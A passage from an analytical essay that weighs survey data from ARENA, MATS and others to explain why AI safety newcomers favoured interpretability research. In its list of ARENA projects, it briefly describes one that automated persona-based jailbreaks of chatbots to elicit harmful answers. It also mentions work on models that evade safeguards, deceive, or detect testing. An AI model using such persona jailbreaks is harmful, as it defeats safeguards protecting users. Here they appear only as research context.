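The number of days of exercises doesn't seem enough to explain why interpretability attracted more people, since RL had almost as many. The content may have mattered more. Much of the RL chapter taught general theory and standard algorithms, and reached RLHF only at the end, whereas the interpretability exercises led straight into current safety research. O'Rourke and McDougall also thought that the RL material had been tested less with users. So "abundance" may be a slightly misleading word for interpretability's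 advantage. A newcomer probably gains more from a few good exercises that end near an open problem than from a long course that leaves her to find one.

ARENA's organisers were admitting that their own course was lopsided and that courses like it had helped to make the field lopsided too. People seldom volunteer such criticism of their own work, which is a reason to believe them. But the admission also credits ARENA with influencing what new researchers do. They made it at a time when money was tight, in a report that argued for running the programme again. They then said that ARENA was in an ideal position to teach other areas in as much depth, so they had something to gain from readers believing that teaching material changes what people work on.

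They may well have been right anyway, since they had watched a class go through the exercises and seen what its members did next. But the same report announced a new monthly series of interpretability puzzles, which suggests that it was hard to stop making more interpretability material, even for people who had decided that other topics needed more attention.

### Nanda in 2025

By the summer of 2025, Nanda was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had supervised about 50 people. Rob Wiblin interviewed him on 17 and 21 July for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

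Nanda, who was then updating his guide for beginners, told Wiblin that interpretability is "unusually easy to self-study". He recommended McDougall's ARENA tutorials and said that learners can start quickly on a free Colab notebook and get good feedback. He also thought they need fewer concepts than they might expect, because the field is shallow enough for newcomers to engage with the latest papers soon.

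When Wiblin asked why the field had attracted so much enthusiasm, Nanda first called interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a problem so fascinating that technical people find it hard to leave alone. He said that AI systems are like alien brains that nobody understands, and that the field promises to explain them, a vision that had appealed to him too. He then added that the work is fun to think about and needs little computing power.

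Wiblin objected that other areas should be just as absorbing, such as AI control, the search for safeguards that work even if a model tries to get around them, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. Nanda replied that most AI safety researchers are bad at marketing. He makes a hobby of presenting research well, and he thinks several others in interpretability are good at it. This would give newcomers a reason to choose interpretability even if the exercises in every area were equally good. A vivid presentation can make the same work look both more enjoyable and more important, so it is hard to classify this reason as one or the other.

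Later in the interview, he said we should expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", partly because it is so fascinating and partly because it has better educational resources than newer areas such as AI control and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result). He agrees with O'Rourke and McDougall that teaching material matters, but gives it less weight than they do.

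Interpretability's popularity may not have drawn people away from other safety work. Nanda thinks many people now in the field would otherwise not be working on safety at all, and that he may be one of them. Good exercises on evaluations might have made no difference to such people, because they were never going to choose evaluations. But Nanda also thinks a bias towards one field leaves people badly distributed between fields.

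His advice about impact follows from this. He still wanted more talented people in interpretability and wasn't sure that its expected value had fallen much, although he had given up hope of understanding models completely. But he said that a newcomer who is indifferent between areas should probably choose a more neglected one. In his written advice for beginners, he similarly says that people who are in the field for safety reasons should check whether a more neglected area also appeals to them. This suggests he didn't believe that nearly everyone had already compared the areas carefully.

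Nanda made an exception for people who suit interpretability especially well. He counts himself among them because he finds the problems pretty and short feedback loops motivate him a lot. Wiblin doubted that many 19- or 20-year-olds are much better suited to one kind of safety research than another. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental evidence, only an intuition that the differences become large among the very best junior researchers.

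Quick feedback still motivates Nanda long after he stopped being a beginner, and this seems to be more because he enjoys it than because it makes the work easier. When course authors list "feedback loops" among the attractions of interpretability, they may mean that feedback makes the work enjoyable or that it makes the work easier.

He also sounded like Shlegeris in 2022 when he said that someone struggling to get into any area might benefit from learning some interpretability, for the technical skills. A person who takes this advice will use the exercises without having decided to work on interpretability.

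Nanda leads a team in the field and depends on good applicants, so it counts in his favour that he sends some of them elsewhere. He mentioned Cody Rushing, a former mentee who now works on AI control at Redwood. In the highlights that Wiblin published, Nanda also says that some people still do the kind of work that was popular three years earlier, such as interpreting small algorithmic tasks, and that he no longer considers it very productive. Problems of that kind were one category in his own list. Old beginner material may have kept people working on them, or those people may have heard his view and disagreed.

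### What the authors could see

None of these people saw a representative sample of newcomers. Most of the people Nanda supervised had applied to work with him, so they had already chosen interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall taught people who had applied for a course with a large interpretability chapter. Shlegeris saw people who wanted to enter AI safety in 2022 and could spend several weeks in Berkeley. Each could see what learners did with the exercises, but not what they would have chosen without the exercises.

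They also influenced one another. Besides borrowing from MLAB, O'Rourke and McDougall based much of the interpretability chapter on Nanda's open-source work. McDougall gave Nanda feedback on the introduction to his open problems, and Nanda sends beginners to McDougall's tutorials. So their shared view that good teaching material made the field popular is weaker evidence than the same opinion from people who had never worked together.

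Their statements about their own choices are more reliable, and they matter because a course author decides what a newcomer sees first. Quick feedback and low costs clearly influenced what O'Rourke and McDougall taught. Nanda warned Wiblin that it is very easy to learn only about interpretability, conclude that it is amazing and never think about another area. Someone who did this would sincerely believe that she had chosen the most important work, even though she had tried only the work that came with exercises.

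## What participants reported in surveys

ARENA has published survey results from six of its eight iterations. Participants reported which parts of the course they liked, how competent they felt before and after, and how long they thought the same material would have taken them alone. The results don't show which research area anyone wanted to work in, so they are only indirect evidence about the ease and importance explanations.

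### How ARENA collected the answers

ARENA participants fill in one survey at the start of the course and another on the last day. Many questions use a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). Others are multiple choice or open-ended, and staff sort the open-ended answers into themes and count them. The fourth iteration, in 2024, used some seven-point scales, which makes its results hard to compare with later ones. For ARENA 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall relied mostly on an exit survey that about 16 people answered. ARENA doesn't seem to have published a report on the third iteration.

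The surveys have no control group, so if a cohort's average rating in evaluations rises from 4 to 7, we can't tell how much it would have risen if the same people had spent five weeks at home with the free exercises. The people who run the course also write the questions and the reports, and they answer to funders. Participants give their final ratings after ARENA has housed them for five weeks and introduced them to researchers, so they may feel generous. But generosity should raise the scores for every topic, so comparisons between topics are more reliable than the averages.

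Another problem with self-ratings is that people's standards change as they learn. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said they realised only during the course how little they had known at the start. Someone who first rates herself 4, later decides she was really a 2, and finishes at 7 will show a gain of 3 points, although she gained 5 by her new standard. ARENA therefore asked the 7.0 participants how accurate their first ratings had been, and roughly equal numbers answered too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most people answered about right, a significant minority too low, and two too high. These answers don't provide a simple way to correct the ratings.

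The table gives the main results. Self-study time is the participants' estimate of how many weeks they would have needed to learn one week's material on their own.

| Measure | Iteration | Interpretability | RL | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectually challenging (median out of 10) | 2.0 | 9 | 7 | not taught |
| Well-structured material (median out of 10) | 2.0 | 9 | 6 | not taught |
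| Favourite part (people) | 5.0 | 8 of 28 | 6 of 28 | 3 of 28 |
| Favourite part (people) | 6.0 | 8 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| Favourite part (people) | 7.0 | 15 of 29 | 5 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| Favourite part (people) | 8.0 | 9 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Self-study time (weeks) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Self-study time (weeks) | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Self-study time (weeks) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
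| Self-study time (weeks) | 7.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Self-study time (weeks) | 8.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in set tasks, afterwards (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Self-rating before and after (out of 10) | 5.0 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 |
| Self-rating before and after (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 |
| Self-rating before and after (out of 10) | 7.0 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 |
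| Self-rating before and after (out of 10) | 8.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

A few of these numbers are uncertain. The 6.0 report gives two different starting averages for interpretability (3.7 and 3.4) and for evaluations (4.2 and 3.9). The lower ones match the 5.0 report exactly, so they are probably left over from it. The 8.0 report gives the final interpretability rating as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the topics.

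### Interpretability was popular, but so was RL

Participants in ARENA 2.0 gave the interpretability chapter the highest median score for well-structured material, 9, compared with 6 for RL and 5 for training at scale, which covered training models across many processors. O'Rourke and McDougall attributed much of the gap to less user testing of the lower-scoring chapters. Participants who wanted to learn about RLHF or training at scale felt they had learned only a little. They complained that they had used ready-made software libraries that hid the details they needed to understand, whereas in the interpretability chapter they had built the transformer themselves.

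Since 5.0, ARENA has asked each participant to name one favourite part of the curriculum. Of the 110 people in the four cohorts, 40 chose interpretability, 28 chose RL, 20 chose the capstone project in the final week, 13 chose the introductory week on neural networks and nine chose evaluations.

Most of interpretability's lead over RL comes from one cohort. In 7.0, 15 people chose interpretability and 5 chose RL. In the other three cohorts combined, the split was 25 to 23, and in 6.0 more people chose RL. If each of the 68 people who chose one of these two topics had decided by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 28 would have come up nearly one time in five. Interpretability's lead over evaluations is much harder to attribute to chance, because coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 9 less than once in 10,000 tries.

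ARENA's participants rarely liked the evaluations week best, and their enthusiasm was split fairly evenly between the two more mathematical subjects, interpretability and reinforcement learning (RL). The surveys are therefore more informative about evaluations than about interpretability. If enjoying a week of exercises were enough to draw people into a research area, ARENA should have produced about as many RL researchers as interpretability researchers.

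The 40 votes may overstate how much people liked interpretability itself, because the same week covers how transformers work and some people may have voted for that. A participant in ARENA 4.0 valued "filling knowledge gaps for how transformers work" alongside interpretability, and one in ARENA 8.0 said the transformer material was among the best in the course.

The order of the weeks might also matter. Interpretability has come before RL and evaluations in all of these courses, when participants are less tired. In ARENA 2.0, the score for structure fell from 9 for interpretability to 6 and then 5 for the chapters after it, which tiredness could partly explain. ARENA swapped the RL and evaluations weeks between 4.0 and 5.0 and reported no substantial difference in how people engaged with them. This is weak evidence against an order effect, but ARENA hasn't tried putting interpretability last.

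### The popular topics take longer to learn alone

Newcomers do not seem to have liked interpretability for its simplicity, since they expected it to take a long time to learn. In every cohort from 4.0 to 8.0, participants thought the interpretability week would take them about twice as long alone as the evaluations week. In 4.0, the estimates were 3.7 weeks and 1.6 weeks. Participants also expected RL, the other popular subject, to be slow to learn alone. Participants in 5.0 named evaluations as the section they could most easily have got through by themselves, but only three of them liked it best.

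The self-ratings show the same pattern. Evaluations had the largest gain and the highest final rating in all four cohorts that rated themselves before and after. In the 8.0 cohort, participants' ratings rose from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations and from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability. A newcomer who only wanted to feel competent quickly would have picked evaluations.

So if ease drew people to interpretability, it was through good exercises and quick feedback, and not because there was little to learn.

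ARENA asked participants in 4.0 to estimate self-study time assuming they would have the course materials but no teaching assistants, lectures or programming partner. Their answers therefore depend on how much material the staff packed into the week and how much help the participant had needed, as well as on how hard the subject is. After 4.0, the organisers took the figure of 1.6 weeks as a sign that the evaluations week needed more challenging material. Evaluations may be as deep a subject as interpretability, but with less material in the course.

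The interpretability estimate also fell sharply, from 3.2 weeks in 7.0 to 2.4 in 8.0, and ARENA doesn't explain why. Better AI coding assistants might have made self-study faster, but they can't fully explain the drop, because the RL estimate rose from 3.0 to 3.3 over the same period. Some people in 8.0 may also have reached only about halfway through the intended interpretability material and estimated the time for that half. Interpretability was still the most popular topic in that cohort, though by only one vote.

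People may also not finish the free exercises on their own. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne, taught ARENA's material on Saturdays in 2025. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the 19 people who completed the course put their chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine put it at 30% or lower. A participant in ARENA 5.0 had lost momentum after a week with the material at home. One in ARENA 8.0 said the main benefit was structure and motivation, more than speed.

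All of these people had signed up for a course, so they probably needed structure more than the average user of the exercises. But their answers suggest that the free material made interpretability easy to try and did less to help people keep going. The material was clearly useful to people who had already committed themselves. Six of the 15 people Nanda trained in one SERI MATS cohort told the organisers that ARENA's material was among their three most helpful resources.

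### Why so few people preferred evaluations

The comments from 8.0 help test the idea that feedback and good exercises matter more than simplicity. If that idea is right, participants who were unenthusiastic about evaluations should have complained about the exercises rather than the subject.

According to ARENA, participants often found the evaluations exercises less polished than those in earlier weeks, with less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and how to tell a real difference from chance. Several of the critics still said that ARENA should keep the evaluations week. They seem to have thought the subject was worth teaching but the exercises weren't good enough. The explanation that new researchers chose mechanistic interpretability because it was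 easier to learn depends on this distinction.

By then ARENA was teaching the week for the fifth time. After the first, 12 of the 33 participants answered ARENA's survey, rating the week 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. They complained most often about bugs in the code. Bugs can be expected to disappear as the week is repeated, and the complaints from ARENA 8.0 are mostly about other things. The lack of feedback on participants' work may be harder to fix, since an evaluation rarely has a known right answer to check against.

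Participants may also have liked interpretability and RL because they were hard. A technically minded person may be prouder of a week spent getting an RL agent to work than of a week spent writing prompts. The 4.0 organisers wanted to fix the bugs in the evaluations week and make it more demanding. Because the week had both problems at once, the surveys can't separate their effects.

The introductory week on neural networks provides a rough test of whether challenge matters as well as feedback. Its exercises have clear answers, and O'Rourke and McDougall had tested it more than the later chapters in 2.0, but it is easier. Between 5.0 and 8.0, 94 people attended it and 13 named it as their favourite, or about 14%, compared with about 8% for evaluations and 36% for interpretability. The week did only a little better than evaluations despite its well-tested exercises, which suggests that challenge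 does matter. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because few people probably join an AI safety bootcamp to revise the basics.

### How people's plans changed

Participants can like a week of exercises without wanting a career in the subject. The surveys contain much less information about careers, and some of it is evidence against the idea that people go on to work in the subjects the exercises covered.

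O'Rourke and McDougall asked the 2.0 participants about the biggest changes in their career plans. Among the most common answers were that they valued working alongside other alignment researchers, felt more confident in their skills, were more interested in grants for independent research, and were more interested in governance, meaning work on the laws, policies and institutions that control AI. Only the last of these four answers was about a particular area of work, and it surprised the organisers, who had meant to produce technical researchers.

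That cohort had done plenty of interpretability exercises and no coding exercises on governance, so at least some people changed direction for reasons unrelated to the supply of exercises. A speaker, other participants or the researchers who shared the office may have persuaded them.

However, the result is weaker than it looks. O'Rourke and McDougall didn't publish how many people gave each answer. Participants who planned to work on interpretability both before and after the course had no change to report. There were probably several of them, since participants said that learning to use TransformerLens and other interpretability tools was among the main things they had hoped to get from the course. The cohort also hadn't given up on technical work. In a reply to a comment on the report, McDougall said that the median participant put their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety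 above 70%.

In ARENA 8.0, 18 of the 26 participants said that their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four of them called the change significant. ARENA didn't publish which way their goals shifted. The 18 could include both a physicist who decided to leave academia for AI safety and an interpretability enthusiast who switched to evaluations. The figure shows that people were still making up their minds during the course, but not whether the exercises influenced them.

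ARENA has asked one career question consistently since 4.0: how confident participants are that AI safety is the right field for them. The average rose in every cohort, by between 0.4 points (in 7.0) and 1.3 points (in 8.0). But the question is about AI safety as a whole, so a participant could answer 9 out of 10 whichever part of the field she preferred.

The comments that ARENA chose to publish are a little more specific. One participant in ARENA 6.0 had come to find research collaborators and said the course had opened "a door for me into the UK mech interp research community". This person seems to have already chosen interpretability and needed contacts. A participant in 5.0 said the course had given them, among other things, an interest in RL. Another said, "I used to overthink theory of change" (the account of how a piece of research would eventually make AI safer), and now felt able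 to take up a project. For this person, practice seems to have partly replaced the kind of comparison that the importance explanation assumes.

In 8.0, by contrast, a participant valued "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". A newcomer who does this may pick up the belief that an area matters from the people she has lunch with, and choose it for that reason. Organisers select such quotations to show the course at its best, so they illustrate how people can choose an area but can't be used to estimate how many chose that way.

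Requests for new material are slightly better evidence, because people tend to ask for what they expect to need. In autumn 2025, eight of the 27 participants in 6.0 thought the course was too short, and one of the main reasons they gave was that interpretability deserved two weeks. By summer 2026, the most frequent requests were for coding with AI agents, attacking models to find their weaknesses, scalable oversight and a deeper treatment of AI control. Interpretability was still the favourite topic in 8.0, but one participant asked whether ARENA should emphasise it less now that the industry's priorities were shifting. People's favourite topic may not be the one they think they need to learn, so counting favourites is a poor substitute for asking them what they want to work on.

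### The question nobody seems to have asked

No bootcamp appears to have published a survey that asks people which research area they preferred before and after the course. Two other programmes that teach ARENA's material came close enough to show what such a survey could have found.

TARA asked its participants every week how confidently they could explain the material to a newcomer. They struggled most with an interpretability exercise on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. At the end, 15 of the 19 were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, and the one who was less motivated blamed the difficulty of the curriculum. Broeren, advertising a later round, reported that 91% were more likely to pursue such a career. Neither result distinguishes between research areas.

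TARA left out RL for lack of time. If people are drawn to what they have practised, TARA's graduates should have been less interested in RL than ARENA's, and a survey question about preferred areas could have tested that. The only available evidence is that several participants asked for the RL material even though the course had given them no exercises on it. This is weak evidence against the ease explanation.

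In Finland, 12 people took a six-week bootcamp in 2025 that combined ARENA's exercises with a week of research. In *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, Vili and Dmitrii describe surveying participants about their knowledge of areas such as evaluations and how much time they spent on AI safety. They planned to ask about time again three months after the course. They don't mention asking which areas participants preferred. However, they asked applicants in interviews how they formed views on different approaches to safety, and Vili met the part-time participants individually to choose the parts of the curriculum that would help them most. A record of those conversations might show what people wanted before they did the exercises.

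ARENA may have similar records. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that the 2.0 application form had several questions about career goals, and that the exit survey covered how participants' views on alignment had changed. They did not publish either set of answers in a form that allows comparison by research area.

ARENA could run a short survey asking applicants which area they would work in if they could start tomorrow, and why, then repeat the questions on the last day of the program and a year later. It could also ask whether they would choose differently if another area had equally good exercises. The applicants ARENA rejected, more than 500 for ARENA 8.0, could take the later surveys too and serve as a rough control group, although the people ARENA accepts are stronger programmers on average.

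One cohort would be too small to show whether a course moves participants towards interpretability. In a class of 27, for example, five people might move towards it during the course and one might move away. If both moves were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 22% of the time. If three cohorts in a row showed the same pattern, the total would be 15 to 3, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. ARENA now runs a course roughly every four months, so it could collect that much data in about a year.

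## What newcomers went on to work on

In the summer of 2023, most of the newcomers' projects for which counts exist were about interpretability. By early 2025, interpretability's share of one large fellowship had fallen to about a quarter, close to its share of established staff. But the organisers deliberately caused much of that fall, so it is poor evidence that newcomers had lost interest.

### Segerie's figures from 2023

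Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety with the French organisation EffiSciences, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023. He thought too many junior researchers were doing interpretability and gave four pieces of evidence of widely varying quality.

The best evidence is a count of the final projects at ARENA 2.0, which ended in June 2023. Of the 16 projects, 14 (88%) were about interpretability. This is unlikely to be luck, since if each project had a 50% chance of being about interpretability, only about two in a thousand courses of this size would have 14 or more. But the participants didn't choose independently. They had done the same exercises, shared an office and listened to the same speakers, so the count is closer to one observation of a class than to 16 observations of newcomers.

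Segerie also reported that interpretability hackathons held by Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, drew 3.12 times as many participants per event as its other technical hackathons. The figure came from Esben Kran and excludes a hackathon on governance. Interpretability's share of all participants depends on how many events of each kind Apart held. It would be about half (3.12 out of 6.12) if there were three other hackathons for every one on interpretability, and about three quarters if there were equal numbers.

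This figure is more useful than it looks because no mentor or course timetable limited which hackathon people could pick. The alternatives included safety benchmarks, which are close to evaluations. But ready-made tools and quick feedback matter most when people have only a few days to produce something, so someone might sensibly choose interpretability for a weekend and still prefer evaluations for a career.

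Segerie gave no numbers for ML4Good or SERI MATS. He wrote that students finishing the last three ML4Good bootcamps, which EffiSciences ran, all started out interested in interpretability, and that the interpretability mentors at SERI MATS were among the hardest to get a place with. He admitted having steered too many people into the area, so the interest at ML4Good was partly due to his own influence. O'Rourke and McDougall mention that ML4Good had also asked to use parts of ARENA's material, so the two bootcamps may have produced the same interest for the same reason.

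He admitted that he had wondered how to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and had gone into interpretability without asking many questions. This is close to the explanation that newcomers chose interpretability because it was easy to start, except that his existing skills made it easy for him, and he didn't mention any tutorials.

Segerie argued that people should leave interpretability for other work, so he had a reason to pick striking figures. But one commenter who strongly disagreed with his argument still concluded from the figures that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

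### The projects and jobs of ARENA's graduates

An ARENA organiser objected in the comments to Segerie's interpretation of the 16 projects. The organisers had wanted the projects to give participants engineering practice and experience working in a group, and at first hadn't planned to push for safety topics. The organiser thought many participants had moved towards interpretability because they spent so much time around people doing interesting work in it.

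This would make the office at least as important as the exercises. A newcomer who sits near interpretability researchers for six weeks hears about their open questions and knows whom to ask for help. Nearly every project was about interpretability, but the organiser added that some participants' opinions of it rose during the course and others' fell, while their opinions of technical safety research as a whole improved more uniformly.

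O'Rourke and McDougall described four of the projects, three of which studied model internals:

- One investigated why a maze-solving network pursues the wrong goal in situations that differ from its training.
- Another traced how language models store information and combine it across a long prompt.
- A third looked for signs of truthfulness in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, using probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations.
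- The fourth didn't look inside at all. It automated a way of getting chatbots to play characters who will answer harmful requests, and it worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B.

The organisers picked these four projects because they found them especially impressive, so we can't use the three-out-of-four figure to estimate how many participants chose internals. The examples are more useful for showing how mentors mattered. Alexandre Variengien, who had co-written the paper on the two-names circuit, mentored the project on information flow. Stephen Casper, who had published a series of criticisms of interpretability research, co-mentored the one on chatbot characters. Joseph Bloom co-mentored the maze project, and most participants also spoke individually with him about their project and about independent research. The same class might have produced different projects with different mentors.

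The jobs look less concentrated than the projects, though there are few to judge from. By the time of the report, one participant had joined OpenAI's evaluations team and another had reached the final round of interviews for a research engineering post at DeepMind. Many of the rest were undergraduates who wouldn't be looking for work for a year or two. Participants said they would return to their degrees, continue their projects, apply for grants or jobs, or take short research fellowships. Several went on to a fellowship in Cambridge.

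O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact everyone again after about six months, but ARENA doesn't seem to have published what they found, or where the five or so full-time participants in its first iteration went. ARENA alumni now work at testing organisations such as Apollo Research, so someone who did an interpretability project in June could easily have been writing evaluations by the following summer. The 88% figure therefore probably overstates how many ARENA graduates stayed in interpretability.

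### MATS before and after it changed its mentors

Figures from MATS, formerly SERI MATS, cover more people and more than one year. Its participants, called scholars, work with mentors for about ten weeks. In the winter of 2023–24, its 63 scholars presented their work at a two-day symposium, and interpretability filled the whole first day. Of all the presentations, 52% featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. The 52% figure is the better one to compare with Segerie's, because he also counted interpretability of all kinds.

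Not all of these scholars were newcomers by a strict definition. Nearly half were students, but 28% had a PhD or were studying for one, and some had done safety research before.

The newcomers do seem to have cared about AI risk. When MATS asked mentors how strongly each scholar was motivated by reducing it, the median rating was 8 out of 10, and mentors rated 85% of scholars 6 or higher. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated but might switch to something else entirely if the work became too inconvenient. These ratings make it hard to argue that interpretability was full of people who only wanted an enjoyable puzzle. They don't explain why so many scholars worked on it, though, because someone who cares a great deal about AI risk may still pick the area where they can start soonest.

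The application process gave people with interpretability practice a clear way to use it. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. Anyone could prepare for this at home with TransformerLens and a list of problems. Beginners would have had a harder time finding a notebook to help them prepare for another mentor's application, which required their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a kind of mathematical model that mixes continuous change with sudden jumps.

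But a place with a popular mentor was hard to get. Acceptance rates that winter ranged from 2.6% to 33%, depending on the mentor. If interpretability mentors were still among the most competitive, as Segerie had said a few months earlier, then the availability of places doesn't fully explain why newcomers chose interpretability, since some could have improved their chances by applying elsewhere. Segerie worried about people who tried hard for places with these mentors, were rejected and lost their motivation.

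After that winter, MATS's organisers decided that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the programme. They planned to support fewer interpretability projects and more work on evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control. In describing how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25, MATS reported how many people had applied in each area, how many it accepted and how many scholars those mentors received.

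| Area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| All areas | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

AI agency here covers theoretical work on how ideal agents behave, cooperate and share values.

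Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS relied on ratings from twelve advisers, half of whom worked on some kind of interpretability, so the low rate probably wasn't due to advisers disliking the area. MATS generally accepted applicants rated above 7 out of 10, and chose among those rated between 5 and 7 partly to make the research more diverse. In an account of the cohort, MATS says it deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research.

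As a result, 18 of the 77 scholars, or 23%, worked with an interpretability mentor. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 52% from a year earlier, which was the share of presentations that featured interpretability, whoever the mentor was. The 23% is based on each mentor's main area, so it leaves out a scholar who used interpretability in a project on control. Some of the drop is probably real, because MATS set out to produce it, but it's impossible to say how much.

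The fall is also almost no evidence of what applicants wanted, because MATS would have had no room for them if half had still preferred interpretability. The seven interpretability mentors did take about 2.6 scholars each, compared with 1.9 for the others. This may be because good applicants were plentiful or because the advisers recommended larger groups for those mentors.

Data on later cohorts don't fill the gap. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors in a similar five-track structure, but no breakdown by area seems to be public. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. Applicants first chose among five broad tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and computing infrastructure. Those interested in interpretability and those interested in evaluations would both have chosen empirical research. About 600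 people advanced to the stage of applying to specific mentors. Their choices of mentor would be the best available record of applicants' preferences if MATS published them by area.

The same analysis found that interpretability mentors gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors valued software engineering and soft skills more. A bootcamp that trains engineers may therefore make its graduates better candidates for control than for interpretability, whatever they practised on. The analysis left out Nanda, who runs his own selection process, so its findings may not apply to the interpretability mentor newcomers are most likely to have heard of.

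### Newcomers and established staff

If the ease explanation is right, a larger share of newcomers than of established researchers should work on interpretability. Testing this requires an estimate of the share of established researchers who work on it.

By one count from September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time at organisations doing technical AI safety research. The count places each organisation in a single area. The organisations it lists under interpretability had 122 people in total, about 20%, and the three it lists under evaluations (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute) had 100, about 16%.

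The 20% figure is rough. All 40 safety staff at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although Anthropic does other safety work, while none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, even though it has an interpretability team. The true share is probably between 13%, if nobody at Anthropic worked on interpretability, and 30%, if everyone at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo did. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with different numbers, and a researcher at another listed organisation said the entry for that organisation was much too low.

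The researchers who applied to be MATS mentors are a second sample of experienced researchers, and 28% of them were in interpretability. This sample is self-selected, so it doesn't represent the field either, but the two estimates are fairly close.

In 2023, the share of people working on interpretability was probably much higher among newcomers than among established staff. About 65 of 540 people, or 12%, worked on it at organisations that existed by the end of that year, based on their 2025 sizes. Counting everyone at DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo as working on interpretability raises the share to 24%. By comparison, interpretability featured in 52% of MATS presentations that winter and 88% of ARENA's final projects the previous summer. The staff numbers would have to be badly wrong to close the gap. Segerie broadly agreed. He was less confident that interpretability was overrepresented among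 senior researchers, although he noted active teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Apollo.

This is fairly good evidence for the ease explanation, and perhaps the best in the counts. It would be stronger if every area had been equally open to the people at ARENA and MATS. MATS picked its mentors first and let them pick the scholars, so a cohort with many interpretability mentors would have produced many interpretability presentations even if applicants had no preference. Newcomers also had no speciality to give up, so they could more easily than established researchers choose a topic because of an argument that it was important.

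In 2025 there was no clear gap between newcomers and established staff. That year, 23% of MATS scholars had interpretability mentors, which is well within the range for established staff. If scholars had been free to choose any topic, this would count against the explanation that newcomers chose interpretability because it was easy to start, since the tutorials were still available and had improved. But MATS had decided roughly how much interpretability to support, so the similar shares mostly reflect its view of a balanced programme.

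The two groups also influence each other. MATS once compared its intake of about 60 scholars with a field of about 500 technical researchers, and recognised that supporting too many mentors of one kind could change what the field works on. Of the 122 people in interpretability organisations in 2025, 57 worked at ones that had started in 2024. Some of them were probably newcomers in 2022 or 2023. If so, the gap narrowed partly because the newcomers became staff, and a comparison made now would understate how unusual their choices were at the time.

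The figures for Segerie's 16 projects in June, the hackathon attendance and the MATS presentations the following March all show a strong preference for interpretability, but they may partly measure the same group of friends. McDougall ran ARENA 2.0 and then joined Nanda's group at MATS, and a participant in ARENA 2.0 could have been counted in all three figures.

The meaning of "interpretability" has also shifted. MATS says that Nanda's scholars in 2026 might study how to detect deception, or use interpretability to stop models from realising that they are being tested. The second project would make an evaluation more reliable, so it could reasonably count as either interpretability or evaluations work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lightweight tools such as probes to concrete safety problems and gives up the aim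 of reverse-engineering the whole model. This work is some way from the exercises on toy transformers, but most of the counts would still include it under interpretability. Interpretability's share of newcomers could therefore stay steady even if their daily work changed a lot.

### Whether the interest came before the tutorials

The influential papers on circuits began to appear in the online journal Distill in 2020, and Anthropic's first paper on circuits in transformers followed in December 2021. A rise in interest during 2021 would be the most informative, because it would come after the first of these papers but before TransformerLens and Nanda's open problems, which came out in 2022.

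All the counts start too late to show whether newcomers took up mechanistic interpretability after the papers came out or only after the tutorials did. The earliest count is from June 2023, when the papers, the library and the first free exercises had all been available for months.

The earlier evidence is more about what organisers offered than what newcomers wanted. Interpretability was a small part of the first MLAB, in January 2022. By October, Redwood Research was recruiting for REMIX, which covered only interpretability, so it must have expected enough good applicants. TransformerLens already existed by then, but Nanda didn't publish his open problems until two months later. This suggests that interest was growing before most of the beginner's material appeared, although Redwood's offer of pay would have attracted applicants to most topics.

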